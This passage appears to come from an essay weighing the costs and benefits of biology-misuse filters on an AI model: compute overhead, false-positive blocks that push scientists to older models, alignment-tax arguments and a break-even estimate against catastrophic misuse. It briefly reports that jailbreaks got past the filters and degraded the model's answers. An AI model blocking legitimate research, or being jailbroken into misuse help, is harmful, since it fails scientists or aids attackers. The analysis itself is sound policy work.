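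The result is less sensitive to the other assumptions. Releasing the model remains better than holding it back until a block costs about $25. With fallback, the cost of a block in that comparison may be close to zero, because a blocked biologist gets an answer from the older model she would have been using anyway.

The cost of compute matters more. With the first-generation filter, eight weeks of extra compute would cost $190, more than the $160 gained, even if the filter never blocked a legitimate question. In this example, the early release is worthwhile because research made filters cheaper. A new model worth more than $23.70 a week to its users would have covered even the first-generation filter's compute cost.

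### A small average and a large loss

For optimists, a total of $8.50 on a $100 bill is good news, because the usual fear about alignment taxes is that careful companies will lose to careless ones. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and barely affects ability. An overhead of 1 per cent gives competitors little excuse for having no filter. The optimists' argument doesn't require safety to make a profit, only to cost little enough that companies under pressure keep paying for it.

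*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and expresses hope for methods that companies would adopt out of self-interest alone. It cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65 per cent disagreed that advancing AI's abilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. That result shows what most of these researchers believe, but it isn't evidence that they are right. The essay also describes its idea as fairly speculative.

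The costs are very different for scientists. At Fable 5's prices, an exchange of the same length costs about 22 cents, so $100 pays for roughly 450 exchanges. If they all concern biology and the revised filter blocks 9 to 15 per cent of them, the older model answers 40 to 67. If each fallback costs the scientist $10, the loss is $400 to $670 for every $100 spent. Even if the older model's answers are nearly as good and each fallback costs only $1, the loss is still far greater than the cost of the safeguards' compute.

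A filter can benefit a company overall and still do scientists a lot of harm, because scientists are a small share of all customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on fairness as well as efficiency. A company that gains from the filter could use part of the gain to compensate them, for example by refunding wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic instead charges for refusals in biology, though refunds would be cheap if false positives are as rare as it says.

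Verified access can also reduce the losses, and is probably more valuable than refunds because it gives the scientists who get it better answers.

### The harm that filters prevent

None of these calculations includes the benefit the filters are meant to provide, which is preventing misuse in biology. Anthropic considers such misuse potentially catastrophic but has not published an estimate of its probability or its cost in dollars, so nobody can calculate what the filters save.

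A break-even calculation shows how large the benefit would have to be. If a company spends $1 billion a year on serving filtered models, and the filter accounts for 8.5 per cent of that, as in the example, the filter costs $85 million a year. If a biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the filter pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least about one in 12,000.

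Lowering the chance of disaster by one in 12,000 seems a low bar, and that is the strongest reason to accept a filter that loses money by every other measure. But the same reasoning makes almost any amount of blocking look justified if the disaster is large enough. If each block cost users $1,000 instead of $10, the filter would cost about $7.5 billion a year and would still be worth having if it lowered the chance by one in 130. There is also no way to measure whether the filter has lowered the chance by one in 12,000.

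The true reduction could be smaller, for instance if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. It could also be larger, because a filter may hinder even attackers who get past it. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaks lowered the model's score on a graduate science exam from 74 to as little as 32 per cent. An attacker who uses such a jailbreak gets bad advice, which a novice couldn't recognise. Anthropic warns that the effect varied a lot between jailbreaks, and that attackers may find some that weaken the model's answers less.

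Blocking research can also do rare but very large harm. The biologist who wrote on Cremieux's blog worries about treatments that arrive late or never. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that the filter delayed a drug, and the delay did $10 billion of harm, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, more than everything else in the account. That chance is as much a guess as the chance of an attack. The 1 per cent of extra compute, the only item Anthropic has estimated, comes to $10 million in the same account.
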